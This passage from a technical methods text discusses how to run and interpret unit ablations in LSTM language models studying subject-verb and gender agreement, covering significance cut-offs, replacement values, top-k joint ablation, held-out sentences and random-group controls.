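The 10-point rule would flag units 815 and 860 on PS and no units on SP. The z-score rule flags all six entries. Its cut-off of −3 corresponds to a drop of about 2 points on PS but only 0.3 points on SP, which is about two sentences in a test of 600.

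A z-score this large mainly reflects how concentrated the effects are. Because s includes the outliers, the squares of all 1,300 z-scores must add up to 1,300, and no single score can be more extreme than about −36. On PS, the four flagged units account for about 1,176 of that total, or 90%. This is strong evidence that a few units matter far more than the rest, but the z-scores would be the same if every effect were ten times smaller.

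The same arithmetic limits how many units the z-score rule can flag. Suppose k of the 1,300 units are equally important and the others have no effect. Each important unit then has a z-score of −√((1,300 − k)/k), which reaches −3 when k is 130. If 200 units each caused the same drop in accuracy, the rule would flag none of them, however large the drop. A plot of all 1,300 changes in accuracy would reveal them. No more than a tenth of the units can fall below −3 in any case, so a short list of flagged units is weak evidence of sparse storage unless the effects are also large.

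A score of −3 is not a reliable significance threshold, because the effects are not normally distributed. If they were, about 0.135% of units would fall below −3 even if none had a special role, or roughly two of the 1,300 in each condition, and a score below −4 would occur in only about 4% of such searches. In fact, most effects are close to zero and a few are very far from it. Each of the 20 Italian networks had a unit below −17.3 in both conditions. The strongest units therefore can't be chance extremes of a normal distribution, but the normal estimate of two false alarms may also be wrong for the weaker units.

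The z-score shows whether a unit is unusual among the network's units, but it doesn't measure sampling error. The paired standard error does, so it helps show whether the unit's effect would be likely to recur with other sentences. For example, if removing a unit turned just two correct answers into wrong ones and no other unit had any effect, that unit would have a z-score of about −36.

Testing more conditions makes false alarms more likely. Sukumaran and colleagues used the −3 cut-off to look for units that carry grammatical gender in French. In one set of tests, they crossed two constructions with four kinds of noun and four distances, giving 32 conditions and 41,600 condition-unit pairs. If the z-scores were normally distributed, about 56 of them would fall below −3. The team focused on units 870, 1098 and 958 in its main network because they passed the cut-off repeatedly, while several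 others passed it in only a few conditions. Repeated low z-scores are better evidence than a single one, although conditions that share words and sentence patterns are not fully independent.

Another option is to flag a unit if accuracy is close to chance after its removal. Lakretz, Crabbé and colleagues (2021) did this in *Can RNNs Learn Recursive Nested Subject-Verb Agreements?* with a small LSTM trained on an artificial language. Its sentences nest subject-verb pairs inside one another, as in "the boy that the girls see smiles", up to five deep in this test. The team scored each verb separately, split the sentences by singular and plural nouns, and flagged units whose removal left accuracy below 0.55. Unit 23 met this threshold for singular nouns at several depths. For plural nouns, units met it only in the deepest sentences. Removing these same units also reduced accuracy significantly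 in shallower sentences, but not to near chance.

A fixed floor like this makes it easier to flag units in conditions where the intact network is already weak. A loss of 14 points is enough to fall below the floor in the PS condition of the English namePP task, where accuracy starts at 68.9%, but a loss of 44 points is needed in the PP condition of nounPP, where it starts at 99.0%. The rule would miss unit 776's 35-point effect on the PS condition of nounPPAdv, and it would flag no unit in any of the 20 Italian networks.

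None of these cut-offs replaces reporting the size of the drop in each condition. Giving that drop with its paired standard error and z-score lets readers see whether a unit is important to the task or merely unusual among units that hardly affect it.

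## Choosing the value that replaces a unit's output

Ablating a unit means replacing its output with some number, and Lakretz and colleagues used zero throughout. But units can also output zero in normal operation, and some do so when the subject is singular, so a zeroed unit can still carry information about number. The choice of replacement can therefore determine whether a unit appears to matter for singular subjects, plural subjects or both.

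### Lost information and misleading values

Replacing a unit's output can do damage in two ways, which Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes the information about the sentence that the unit's output carried. Spoofing adds wrong information. The new value may make the network treat the sentence as a different one, for example if the unit outputs its usual value for "the boy near the car" after the network has processed "the boys near the car". It may also conflict with the information in the other units and put the network in a state that never arose in training, where its predictions may not be sensible. Researchers call such activations off-distribution.

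Only the damage from deleting a unit's information shows how much the network relies on that information. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, make a similar distinction between lost information and abnormal activations. They expect the damage from lost information to be the same for every constant, and the damage from abnormal activations to grow with the constant's distance from the unit's usual value. In an LSTM, an abnormal value also feeds into the gates of the unit's own layer at the next word, so the disturbance can build up before the verb.

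### Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation

Zero ablation needs no data and is the same for every experimenter, so results are easy to reproduce. It is also the only choice equivalent to cutting the unit's connections. But training does not ensure that zero is a neutral value. Most of the units that Pochinkov's team plotted in the transformer RoBERTa had activations centred near zero, but a minority did not, and some had two peaks, both away from zero.

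Mean ablation replaces the output with the unit's average over a set of reference sentences. This keeps the average input to the rest of the network unchanged, but the result depends on the reference set. If all the reference sentences have plural subjects, the mean is roughly the unit's plural value, so using it in other plural sentences changes almost nothing. A number unit also behaves differently before and after the subject, so a single average over all words may fit neither part of the sentence. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, take a separate mean at each word position. This works well with agreement templates, where all sentences in a task have the same number of words.

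The experimenter can replace a unit's output with the same constant v at every word by making a small change to the weight-zeroing method. Before zeroing the unit's outgoing columns, the experimenter adds v times each column to the biases of the gates, candidates or word scores it feeds. If the replacement value differs between positions, the experimenter has to run the network word by word.

Resample ablation replaces the unit's output with its output on another, randomly chosen sentence. The replacement is a value that the unit really takes, although it may still conflict with the other units. The effect depends on the sentence drawn, because its subject may have the same number as the original, which changes little, or the opposite number, which makes the unit carry the wrong number. The experimenter therefore has to average over many draws.

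The effect of resampling also depends on where the replacement values come from. Pochinkov and co-authors drew them from runs on random characters, random tokens and machine-generated text. When they replaced the outputs of half the attention neurons in the transformer Mistral 7B with these values, next-token accuracy fell from 60% to between 18% and 27%. It fell only to 48% when they used zero and to 50% when they used the mean. Resampling from well-matched sentences would probably do less harm.

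The same study proposed using the unit's most common value, which did slightly better than the mean in Mistral, at 51%. This would be a poor choice for a number unit on agreement sentences. If the unit's values have one peak for singular subjects and another for plural ones, the most common value is at one of those peaks, and the replacement would favour that grammatical number.

Optimal ablation uses the constant that harms the network least. Li and Janson define it as

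v* = the v that minimises E[L(network with the unit fixed at v, intact network)]

where L measures how far the ablated network's predictions are from the intact network's, and E is the average over the test sentences. They prove that no replacement chosen independently of the sentence can have a lower expected loss. Resampling, for instance, amounts to drawing a constant at random, so its expected loss is an average over constants, and an average cannot be lower than its smallest member. Any extra loss from zero, mean or resample ablation must therefore come from spoofing.

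That extra loss was large in their test, where the transformer GPT-2 small had to identify which of two named people was receiving an object. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11% of the loss under zero ablation, 33% of that under mean ablation and 18% of that under resampling. The choice of replacement value also changed how the components ranked in importance. For a reference ranking, they replaced each component's activation with its value on a matched prompt with different names. The ranking from optimal ablation had a rank correlation of 0.91 with this reference, compared with 0.83 for mean ablation and 0.59 for zero ablation. The components were whole attention heads and blocks of neurons, each with many values, so the figures may be quite different for a single LSTM unit.

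For such large components, the experimenter has to search for the constant by gradient descent. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate mechanisms in networks, starts from the mean and takes up to 1,000 steps, stopping early if the validation loss has not improved for 150 steps. An LSTM unit has only one output, so it is simpler to try 21 values from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and plot the loss. This takes 210 test runs for the top ten units, compared with 27,300 for all 1,300.

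Optimal ablation depends on the choice of sentences as much as mean ablation does. If the test set contains only plural subjects, the best constant for a plural unit is close to its plural value, and the unit will appear useless.

### Uni-polar and bi-polar units

How far zero is from neutral depends on how a unit encodes number. Lakretz and colleagues distinguish bi-polar units, which take opposite signs for singular and plural, from uni-polar units, which are active for one number only and stay near zero for the other. Unit 815 of the Italian Gulordava network is bi-polar, and units 776 and 988 of the English network are uni-polar.

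Both schemes are common. In 19 of the 20 Italian networks, the unit with the largest single-ablation effect showed the long-range pattern, storing the subject's number until the verb despite the attractor. Seven of these 19 units were bi-polar and the other 12 uni-polar. The networks differ only in their random starting weights, so these seem to determine which scheme emerges. One network can also contain both schemes, as in the Italian Gulordava network, where the second-ranked unit is a uni-polar plural unit.

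### Replacement values as doses

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place all replacement values on one scale. They use pairs of prompts that differ only in the property of interest, such as a true statement and a false one. For agreement, a pair would be "the boys near the car" and "the boy near the car". Let a be the unit's value on the sentence under test and a′ its value on the other version. Then

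m = (a + a′)/2, Δ = a′ − a, λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

where v is the replacement value and λ is the dose. At λ = +1 the unit keeps its normal value and nothing changes. At λ = 0 it sits halfway between its two values and favours neither number. At λ = −1 it has the value that belongs to the other version, so its signal is reversed.

Suppose a bi-polar unit outputs +0.8 for plural subjects and −0.8 for singular ones (all activations here are invented). The midpoint m is 0, so replacing the output with zero gives λ = 0 on both versions and removes the signal.

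A uni-polar plural unit might output 0.8 for plural subjects and 0 for singular ones, giving a midpoint of 0.4. On a plural sentence, Δ = 0 − 0.8 = −0.8, and replacing the output with zero gives λ = 2(0.4 − 0)/(−0.8) = −1, so the unit has the value it would have after a singular subject. On a singular sentence, Δ = +0.8 and λ = +1, so the ablation changes nothing.

The table adds other replacement values, and a third unit that is active for both numbers but more so for plural.

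| Output for plural, singular | Replacement | v | λ on plural sentences | λ on singular sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.8, −0.8 | zero, or mean of a balanced set | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8, 0 | zero | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| 0.8, 0 | mean of a balanced set | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8, 0 | mean of plural sentences only | 0.8 | +1 | −1 |
| 0.9, 0.3 | zero | 0 | −2 | +2 |

Zero lies outside the third unit's normal range. On singular sentences, setting the unit to zero increases its output by 2, which strengthens the singular signal and could even improve accuracy.

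Replacing the unit's output with a constant always gives the two versions of a sentence opposite doses, because Δ changes sign between them while m stays the same. The constant makes the unit's output identical for both versions, and may also push both towards the same grammatical number. It cannot make singular sentences look plural and plural ones look singular at the same time.

The mean is neutral only if the reference set is balanced between singular and plural subjects. If a fraction q of the reference sentences have the same grammatical number as the sentence under test, the average dose is 2q − 1. Of Linzen and colleagues' Wikipedia sentences, 68% have singular subjects, so a mean taken over them would favour the singular, with an average dose of +0.36 on singular sentences and −0.36 on plural ones.

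Even a balanced mean can miss the midpoint of a particular pair. Suppose the mean is 0.4, but one pair has values of 0.7 (plural) and 0.5 (singular). The dose on the plural version is then −2, although the output has moved by only 0.3. Ahmad and colleagues found doses with magnitudes as large as 5.1 under mean ablation. Resampling from a balanced set gives a dose of roughly +1 or −1, depending on the other sentence's grammatical number.

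In four transformers judging whether statements were true or false, the effects of later parts of the network varied almost linearly with the dose between +1 and −1. These parts included some "counterweights" that oppose the ablated unit. Lines fitted to three doses explained 65% to 91% of the variation at other doses, depending on the model. Beyond −1, the response levelled off.

The formula applies to any unit with two values to compare, but the linear response may not hold in LSTMs. A second-layer unit's direct effect on the verb scores is linear, because the output layer multiplies the unit's output by a weight, but its effect through other units' gates is nonlinear. The dose also differs from word to word. Before the subject, both versions of the sentence are identical, so Δ is 0, the dose is undefined, and any change to the unit's output is only a disturbance.

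### One-sided effects and comparisons between networks

Suppose the plural verb's score minus the singular verb's score is −2 + 5h, where h is the output of the uni-polar unit above and −2 comes from the rest of the network. The difference is +2 for plural subjects, where h = 0.8, and −2 for singular subjects, where h = 0. The network chooses the correct verb in each case, with a success probability of 0.88.

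Fixing h at zero gives a difference of −2 for every sentence. Accuracy falls to 0% on plural subjects and stays at 100% on singular ones. Fixing h at the balanced mean of 0.4 gives a difference of 0 for every sentence, so the network has no preference. Both ablations remove the same information, but fixing h at zero makes the unit appear to matter only for plural subjects. Before ablation, the network also depended on the unit for singular subjects, because an output near zero distinguished them from plural ones.

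If zero ablation lowers accuracy for only one number, that is therefore weak evidence that the unit serves only that number. This fits Lu and colleagues' suggestion that zero ablation hid the role of units 776 and 988 for the other number. If unit 776's output after a singular subject is close to zero, then zero ablation gave the unit its singular value in sentences with two plural nouns, which would also explain why it hurt accuracy in the PP condition of nounPP.

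Repeating the test with a balanced mean would check this explanation. If it is right, the loss on PP should shrink and a loss should appear on SP. Ablating the singular unit 988 causes no comparable loss on SS, which fits the explanation less well, though the network may have a larger margin for error there.

Comparisons between networks have the same problem. Suppose a second network has a score difference of 2.5h, where h is the bi-polar unit's output of ±0.8. Its intact scores are also +2 and −2, so it behaves identically to the first network. Each network gets all its information about number from one unit. Zero ablation reduces the second network to chance on both singular and plural subjects, whereas it makes the first fail on all plural subjects and no singular ones. An experimenter who looked only at PS would conclude that the first network depends more on its unit.

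The contrast between the English and Italian results on PS (a drop of 44 points against 19) could partly arise this way, because unit 776 is uni-polar and unit 815 is bi-polar. Averaging the drops over SP and PS would only reduce the problem, because accuracy does not fall in proportion to the dose. Giving every unit a dose of zero would allow a better comparison.

### How much the choice matters in transformers

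Two recent studies of transformers ran their ablations twice, replacing units' outputs with zero in one run and with a mean in the other. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, ablated the 1% of units that responded most strongly to each of 67 grammatical phenomena, in seven language models. Zero ablation lowered accuracy by 7.61 points on average, and mean ablation by 7.88. But ablating a random 1% of units lowered accuracy by 1.68 points with zero and 5.82 with a mean, so the gap between the selected units and random ones was about 6 points under zero ablation and 2 under mean ablation.

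The "mean" used in mean ablation was a single number for each phenomenon and model, averaged over all units in all layers, so it could have been far from most units' own averages. In five of the seven models this number was almost exactly zero, which made mean ablation and zero ablation nearly the same intervention, and their drops across phenomena correlated at 0.988 or higher. In the other two models, Gemma and GPT-2 XL, the mean often differed clearly from zero, and the correlations were 0.77 and 0.54.

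The extra damage from random ablation presumably also came from these two models. If the other five contributed nothing, it averaged more than 14 points in each of the two. Most randomly chosen units have no special role in the grammatical phenomenon tested, so the damage seems to come from unsuitable replacement values rather than lost information. An experimenter who changes the replacement value therefore has to repeat the random-unit control with the new value.

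Li and Subramani gave each component its own mean at each word position, and their results changed much less. They used two methods to select sets of components important for six tasks in five models. For attention heads and blocks of neurons, the drops under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.97. For sets of individual neurons, the correlation was 0.86 with one selection method and 0.80 with the other.

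They also compared each set with a random set of the same size, dividing the difference in accuracy by the intact model's accuracy. With the first method, the result for neurons was 0.49 under both zero and mean ablation. With the second, it was 0.50 under zero ablation and 0.45 under mean ablation. The largest change was in an instruction-tuned Llama model, from 0.49 to 0.36. The main conclusions did not change, but these sets typically contained hundreds or thousands of neurons. Results for large sets can agree even if many individual neurons would change rank, and a search for number units depends on individual ranks.

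### Matching the value to the question in an LSTM

According to the post *transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, the type of ablation determines the task that the rest of the network has to perform. An experimenter therefore needs to decide what that task should be before choosing the replacement value.

Zero is the right choice for reproducing the English and Italian results, and it is adequate for a first search. Setting units to zero can miss uni-polar units in the conditions where their output is normally near zero, so the search has to include both SP and PS. Recording each unit's average output at the last word before the verb, separately for singular and plural subjects, requires one extra run of the intact network. These averages can then be used to calculate how much setting a unit to zero changes its output on average, for all 1,300 units.

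The best replacement for measuring how much the network relies on a unit's information about number is the midpoint, at each word, of the unit's outputs on the singular and plural versions of the same sentence. This gives a dose of zero in every pair with a contrast and preserves the unit's information about the particular nouns. A mean over a balanced set at each position is simpler to compute, but it also removes the information about the nouns. The set has to be balanced for the number of both the subject and the attractor.

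To test whether a unit's value can change the verb, the experimenter must run the singular and plural versions of the sentence in parallel and swap the unit's outputs between them, a dose of −1 for both. If the network relies mainly on this unit, it should then assign a higher probability to "greets" than to "greet" after "the boys near the car", and the reverse after "the boy near the car". Replacing the output with a constant cannot produce both errors, because the unit then has the same value in both sentences.

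Optimal ablation tests only whether the network can do without the unit's information when the replacement value is as harmless as possible. It is a useful check when zero ablation causes a large drop in accuracy. If accuracy recovers with another constant, on a test set balanced for number, most of the drop came from the value zero and not from the loss of the unit. Optimal ablation is also worth considering when many units are replaced at once, especially in keep-only tests, which replace the output of every unit outside a small group, because hundreds of slightly wrong values can add up to a large disturbance even if each would be harmless alone.

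## Ranking the units and ablating the top k together

None of the 20 Italian networks fell to chance after losing a single unit, so the experimenter has to silence several units at once to find out how many the network depends on. Testing every possible group would take far too long. The 1,300 units form 1,300 × 1,299 / 2 = 844,350 pairs, about 365 million triples and about 3.7 × 10²⁴ groups of ten. If testing every single unit takes an hour, testing every pair takes 27 days and testing every triple takes 32 years.

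In their 2020 study, Lakretz and colleagues used the single-unit results to choose which groups to test. The procedure has four steps:

1. Sort the 1,300 units by the accuracy that remains when each is silenced alone, lowest first.
2. Silence the first unit in this order and run the agreement test.
3. Leave it silenced, silence the next unit as well, and run the test again. Continue until the first ten units are silent.
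4. Plot accuracy against k, the number of silenced units, with the intact network at k = 0.

Ablating the top k units together adds only ten test runs to the 1,300 of the single-unit search. The result for k = 1 must match the top unit's earlier result exactly, so that run also checks the code. The ranking stays fixed, even though ablating the first unit may change how much the others matter. The method also assumes that units that matter together noticeably hurt performance when ablated alone, which can fail when units compensate for one another.

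### One ranking or one per condition

"Accuracy" in the first step could mean accuracy in one condition or an average over several. In the Italian Gulordava network, this choice changes how the units rank. The table shows the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, for the four units that stood out. The values for every unit except 815 are estimates from the published z-scores.

| Unit | Drop on SP | Drop on PS | Average drop |
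|---|---|---|---|
| 815 | 3 | 19 | 11 |
| 860 | under 0.3 | about 13 | about 6.5 |
| 1119 | about 0.7 | about 5.5 | about 3 |
| 782 | under 0.3 | about 5 | about 2.5 |

Unit 1119 comes second on SP but third on PS. Averaging the two conditions gives the same order as PS because the drops on PS are much larger. An experimenter who ranked units by the average would silence units 815 and 860 at k = 2, although unit 860 alone has almost no effect on SP. The SP curve would probably look flatter than with units 815 and 1119, and the network would seem to store singular subjects more robustly than it does. Averaging also obscures that units 815 and 1119 matter in both conditions, while 860 and 782 matter mainly for plural subjects.

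Averaging would be even more misleading in the English network, where unit 776 matters for plural subjects and unit 988 for singular ones. Ablating 776 alone brings PS accuracy near chance, and ablating 988 alone does the same to SP accuracy. If neither unit had any effect in the other's condition, average accuracy over SP and PS would fall from 89.6% to 67.6% without 776, and to 51.1% without both. On the averaged curve, accuracy would appear to reach chance only after both units are ablated.

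A separate ranking for each condition avoids both problems. Testing each ranking on both SP and PS takes 20 runs instead of 10 and shows whether the units that matter most for plural subjects also matter for singular ones.

### Accuracy, success probability and ties

Accuracy on 600 sentences changes in steps of one sentence, or 0.17 points, so many units have exactly the same score. The published z-scores, whose squares must add up to 1,300, give a rough estimate of how many. On SP, units 815 and 1119 account for about 952 of that total. The other 1,298 units share the remaining 348, so their typical z-score is √(348/1,298), or about 0.5. This corresponds to about 0.05 points, or a third of a sentence. Roughly nine in ten of these units must therefore leave the number of correct answers unchanged when ablated alone.

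The third to tenth places in an SP ranking then go to units whose ablation makes the model get only one or two more sentences wrong, and dozens may tie for them. Sorting software often keeps tied units in their original order, which would favour low-numbered units and therefore the first layer. Breaking ties randomly and repeating the procedure shows how much the order of tied units matters, but a finer measure is better.

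Ranking units by success probability rarely produces ties. Ablating some units weakens the network's preference for the correct verb without reversing it. These units rank above units with no effect when the measure is success probability, but tie with them when it is accuracy.

Success probability hardly changes when the correct verb form already scores much higher than the incorrect one. Reducing the difference in raw scores from 8 to 6 lowers the success probability from 0.9997 to 0.9975, while reducing it from 1 to −1 lowers it from 0.73 to 0.27. The raw difference falls by 2 in both cases. It is also a natural measure for choosing units to silence together, because the direct contributions of second-layer units to the verb scores add up. But a few sentences with very large differences can dominate its average, so it is worth checking against accuracy.

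### Noise and held-out sentences

A ranking from 600 sentences is only an estimate of the ranking over all the sentences the template can produce. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, apply this reasoning to the search for circuits, the sub-networks responsible for a particular task. The experimenter measures each component's true average effect with some error, then applies a selection rule to the measurements to get a list of components. Small fluctuations in the measurements can change the list substantially.

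To see how much the circuits varied, they resampled their data 100 times for each of three tasks, including subject-verb agreement, and repeated the whole search each time. They also varied the prompts and the search settings. The circuits from three transformers were highly unstable under almost all these changes. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of components in both lists divided by the number in at least one. Two top-ten lists that share eight units have a Jaccard index of 8/12, or 0.67.

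A ranking of LSTM units by exact ablation may be more stable than the selections of Méloux and colleagues, who chose among the many connections in a transformer, mostly with fast approximations to ablation. The experimenter can check the ranking's stability from the verb scores saved during the single-unit search, without running the network again. In each of 100 rounds, the experimenter draws 600 sentences at random with replacement, recomputes the accuracy with each unit silenced, and records the top ten units. A unit that appears in nearly all of these lists is reliably in the top ten.

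Noise also distorts the joint-ablation curve if the experimenter ranks and tests the units on the same sentences. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, call this circular analysis, or double dipping. Suppose that 1,290 of the units have no real effect, but that silencing each one changes about three of the 600 answers in random directions. The standard error of each change in accuracy is then √3/600, or 0.29 percentage points. The highest-ranked of these units will appear to lower accuracy by about 1 point, because the largest of 1,290 chance results lies about 3.3 standard errors from zero. If the experimenter then silences it together with other units and tests on the same sentences, much of that spurious loss will probably reappear. The curve could keep falling by up to a point for each ineffective unit added, but this decline would disappear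 on new sentences.

The remedy is to rank the units on one half of the sentences and test them on the other. Kryvosheieva and colleagues did this in their study of transformers, with 500 sentence pairs for each step. To check whether the selection was stable, they also selected units separately on each half. The two sets overlapped by between 63% and 95%, depending on the grammatical phenomenon, compared with about 1% when they assigned the labels "grammatical" and "ungrammatical" at random. They selected the units whose activations differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, so these figures may not apply to a ranking by ablation. Phenomena with higher overlap did not show significantly larger ablation effects, so a stable selection can still consist of units that matter little.

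When the sentences come from templates, the two halves should also differ in vocabulary. A random split of the nounPP sentences puts all 15 verbs in both halves, so a unit that matters for only one of those verbs could rank highly in both. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that search methods returned structurally different circuits for the same task when the input words came from different frequency bands, though the circuits carried out the same computation. Ranking units on some of the nouns and verbs and testing them on the rest would show whether the top units depend on the word list.

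### What the Italian study reports and leaves open

Lakretz and colleagues do not say whether they ranked the units by accuracy or success probability, whether each condition had its own ranking, how they handled ties or whether they held out any sentences. One figure caption refers to the top ten units for the PS condition, and the online folder of activation plots for the top-k study is also labelled PS, so they evidently ranked units for PS. It is unclear whether they used the same ranking for the SP curves. If they did, those curves may understate how much SP accuracy depends on a few units.

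These choices probably make little difference to the first two places on PS, since no other unit comes close to units 815 and 860. Units 1119 and 782 are only about half a point apart and could easily swap places on other sentences. Beyond fourth place on PS and second on SP, the order probably depends heavily on sampling noise and how ties are handled.

### The results for 20 Italian networks

Lakretz and colleagues ran the procedure on the released Gulordava network and the 19 retrained ones. On PS, mean accuracy reached chance at k = 2. No network reached chance after losing one unit, but every network did with fewer than four units silenced, so each must have reached it at k = 2 or k = 3.

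Mean PS accuracy keeps falling as k increases, to about 0.1. At that accuracy, the networks choose the singular verb for a plural subject in about nine sentences out of ten, which Lakretz and colleagues attribute to a default bias towards the singular. Accuracy stays higher on SP than on PS. The difference is consistent across all 20 networks and statistically significant at every k, including k = 0, so part of it exists before any ablation.

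Silencing units together appears to do more damage than the sum of their single effects. In the released network, the accuracy drops from silencing the four units that stood out on PS one at a time total about 42 points. None of the next six units had a z-score below −3, so silencing any one of them lowered accuracy by less than about 2 points. If the effects were additive, silencing all ten would leave at least 39% accuracy. Mean accuracy over the 20 networks with ten units silenced is about 10%, although the published text does not give the released network's own figure.

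All 20 networks agreed, which is fairly strong evidence that the result does not depend on lucky starting weights. If only 86% of networks trained this way reached chance on PS with fewer than four units silenced, the probability that all 20 would do so would be 0.86²⁰, or about 5%. The true share is probably above 86%, but this applies only to networks with the same design, training text and settings.

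The study's main text puts the mean sparsity of plural encoding below 0.2%, while the figure caption puts the share of units that encode plural below 0.4%. The first figure is based on the two units that must be ablated for mean accuracy to reach chance, since 2/1,300 is 0.15%. The second may be based on the maximum of four units needed in any network, since 4/1,300 is 0.31%. But the caption mentions only two units, which are also 0.31% of the 650 in a single layer, so the second figure may instead come from dividing by the wrong total. Both figures measure the share of units that must be ablated to bring PS accuracy to chance, and other units may also encode number.

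### Gender agreement

Lakretz and colleagues also tested the same 20 networks on gender agreement between subjects and adjectives. In "il ragazzo accanto alla donna è basso" ("the boy next to the woman is short"), the adjective is masculine because "ragazzo" is, and "donna" is a feminine attractor. The test compares the probabilities of "basso" and "bassa". Its incongruent conditions are MF, with a masculine subject and a feminine attractor, and FM, with the reverse. They ranked the units again for this task. In the released network, the top gender unit is 1100, and the top number unit is 815.

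Silencing one unit sharply lowers mean accuracy. With three units silenced, it is 0.56 ± 0.04 on MF and 0.52 ± 0.02 on FM. If the ± values are standard errors over the 20 networks, like the shading in the plotted curves, neither mean differs clearly from chance. The standard deviation between networks on MF would then be 0.04 × √20, or about 0.18, so some networks were probably still well above chance after losing three units. That would make the gender result less uniform than the number result.

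Mean accuracy fell below chance for plural subjects but not in either gender condition, and Lakretz and colleagues found no default bias towards one gender. The networks, the replacement value and the range of k were the same in the number and gender tests, so setting up to ten highly ranked units to zero does not by itself make a network choose the wrong form in most sentences.

### Random groups of the same size

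Silencing ten units might harm a network whichever ten they are. To test this, the experimenter silences many random groups of ten and counts how many do as much damage as the located group. If m is the number of random groups and b the number that do at least as much damage, the p-value is

p = (b + 1) / (m + 1)

Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain why 1 is added to both numbers. If the located group were another random group, it would be equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all m + 1 groups by damage, so its probability of ranking in the top b + 1 would be (b + 1)/(m + 1). With 1,000 random groups, the smallest possible p-value is 1/1,001, just under 0.001, which occurs when no random group does as much damage as the located group.

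The simpler formula b/m gives a p-value of zero when b is zero, which is a problem when an experimenter runs many tests. Phipson and Smyth give the example of a study with 1,000 random permutations for each of 30,000 genes. Even if no gene had any effect, about 30 would have a p-value of exactly zero and would remain significant after any correction for multiple tests.

Lakretz and colleagues (2019) compared two sets of units in the English network with 1,000 random groups of equal size. The first set was ten short-range number units, which store the number of the latest noun and lose it when another noun arrives. Silencing them, with or without units 776 and 988, significantly lowered accuracy on each of the easier tasks (p < 0.01), so at most nine of the 1,000 random groups can have done as much damage in any of these tests.

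The second set consisted of "syntax units", from which a regression model could predict how deeply the current word is nested in the sentence's structure. The table gives the published p-values for silencing these units together and the number of random groups inferred from each p-value using Phipson and Smyth's formula.

| Test | p-value | Random groups at least as harmful, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
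| nounPP, SP | < 0.001 | 0 |
| nounPPAdv, SP | 0.011 | 10 |
| Linzen's natural sentences | 0.024 | 23 |
| nounPPAdv, PS | 0.034 | 33 |
| nounPP, PS | 0.052 | 51 |

The last result narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold, but this matters little because a p-value near 0.05 from 1,000 random groups has a standard error of about 0.007. Another 1,000 groups could easily have put it below the threshold. Correcting for five tests matters more. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, lowering it to 0.01, and only the SP condition of nounPP passes. However, that correction is strict for tests that share a network and a set of units, and all five results point in the same direction. The evidence that the syntax units matter for agreement is reasonable, but weaker than four significant results out of five might suggest.

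This kind of p-value is harder to interpret for the top k units. Lakretz and colleagues found the short-range and syntax units from their activations and weights, without using the accuracy lost in ablation, whereas the top k units are chosen because silencing them lowered accuracy the most. On the sentences used for the ranking, silencing the top k would probably lower accuracy more than silencing most random groups, even if all the differences between units were noise. The control therefore needs held-out sentences. Even then, a low p-value only shows that the located units matter more than most, so the experimenter should also report how much accuracy the model loses when each kind of group is silenced.

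The experimenter must also decide whether to draw the random groups from the whole model or only from the part outside the group being tested. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested whether removing a known circuit does more damage than removing at least 90% of random circuits of the same size. With 100 random circuits and a 5% significance level, the known circuit has to do more damage than at least 96 of them. All four circuits that researchers had discovered in transformers passed when the random circuits came only from the rest of the model, but one failed when they came from the whole model. Random circuits from the whole model can do damage because they include parts of the known circuit.

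This problem is small in a network with 1,300 units. A random group of ten has a 10/1,300 chance of including unit 815, so only about eight of 1,000 groups would contain it. Drawing from the whole network also justifies the formula for p, which requires the located group to be a possible draw.

It matters more that the random units resemble the located ones. Makin and Orban de Xivry recommend a control that differs from the experimental manipulation only in the property under study. Units 776, 988 and 815 are all in the second layer, which feeds the word predictions directly. Random groups drawn from both layers would contain about as many first-layer as second-layer units. Removing first-layer units may do a different amount of damage, so drawing only from the second layer makes the comparison fairer. Matching the random and located units' average activity also helps, because setting them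 to zero then changes their outputs by similar amounts.

Lakretz and colleagues report no random-group control for the top-k curves of the Italian networks. Testing 1,000 random groups for each k from 1 to 10 would take 10,000 runs per network, nearly eight times as many as the single-unit search. Testing 99 groups for each k would take 990 runs, and the smallest possible p-value would be 0.01. In the released network, silencing a typical unit outside the top four changes PS accuracy by only about 0.2 points, so silencing two or three random units would be very unlikely to reduce accuracy to chance. The control would be more informative at k = 10, where the located group includes several units with little individual effect and the damage from silencing ten units together is harder to predict.

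## Reading the joint-ablation curve

The Italian networks averaged chance accuracy on PS sentences with two units silenced, and about 10% with ten silenced. The curve alone does not support the conclusion that two units store the plural, or that the other 1,298 hardly matter. The 10% also needs explaining, because a network that had only lost information about the subject should still be right about half the time.

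### Needed, but not necessarily enough

If accuracy on held-out sentences falls steeply, and much further than with random groups of the same size, the network depends on the silenced units. This conclusion holds only for the construction and replacement value tested. For example, the English network depends on unit 776 in "the boys near the car greet" but not in "the boys greet".

A set of units can be necessary for the task without being sufficient, and some of its members may not store number but only help other units store it. Lakretz and colleagues found that the activity of unit 1150 in the English network rises between the subject and the verb, then drops abruptly, and that the unit connects strongly to the gates of units 776 and 988. Silencing unit 1150 could make those two units lose the subject's number, even though unit 1150 tracks the sentence's structure rather than its number.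 In the released Italian network, silencing the third-ranked unit lowers the PS score by about 5.5 points, yet Lakretz and colleagues saw no clear long-range number pattern in its activity.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) uses three kinds of gate to describe the general problem. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs any one of them, and an ADDER gate sums them. To preserve a behaviour, a set must include every input to the AND and ADDER gates but only one input to each OR gate. To destroy it, an experimenter must remove every input to the OR and ADDER gates but only one input to each AND gate. The smallest sets that preserve and destroy the behaviour are therefore the same only if all contributions add up.

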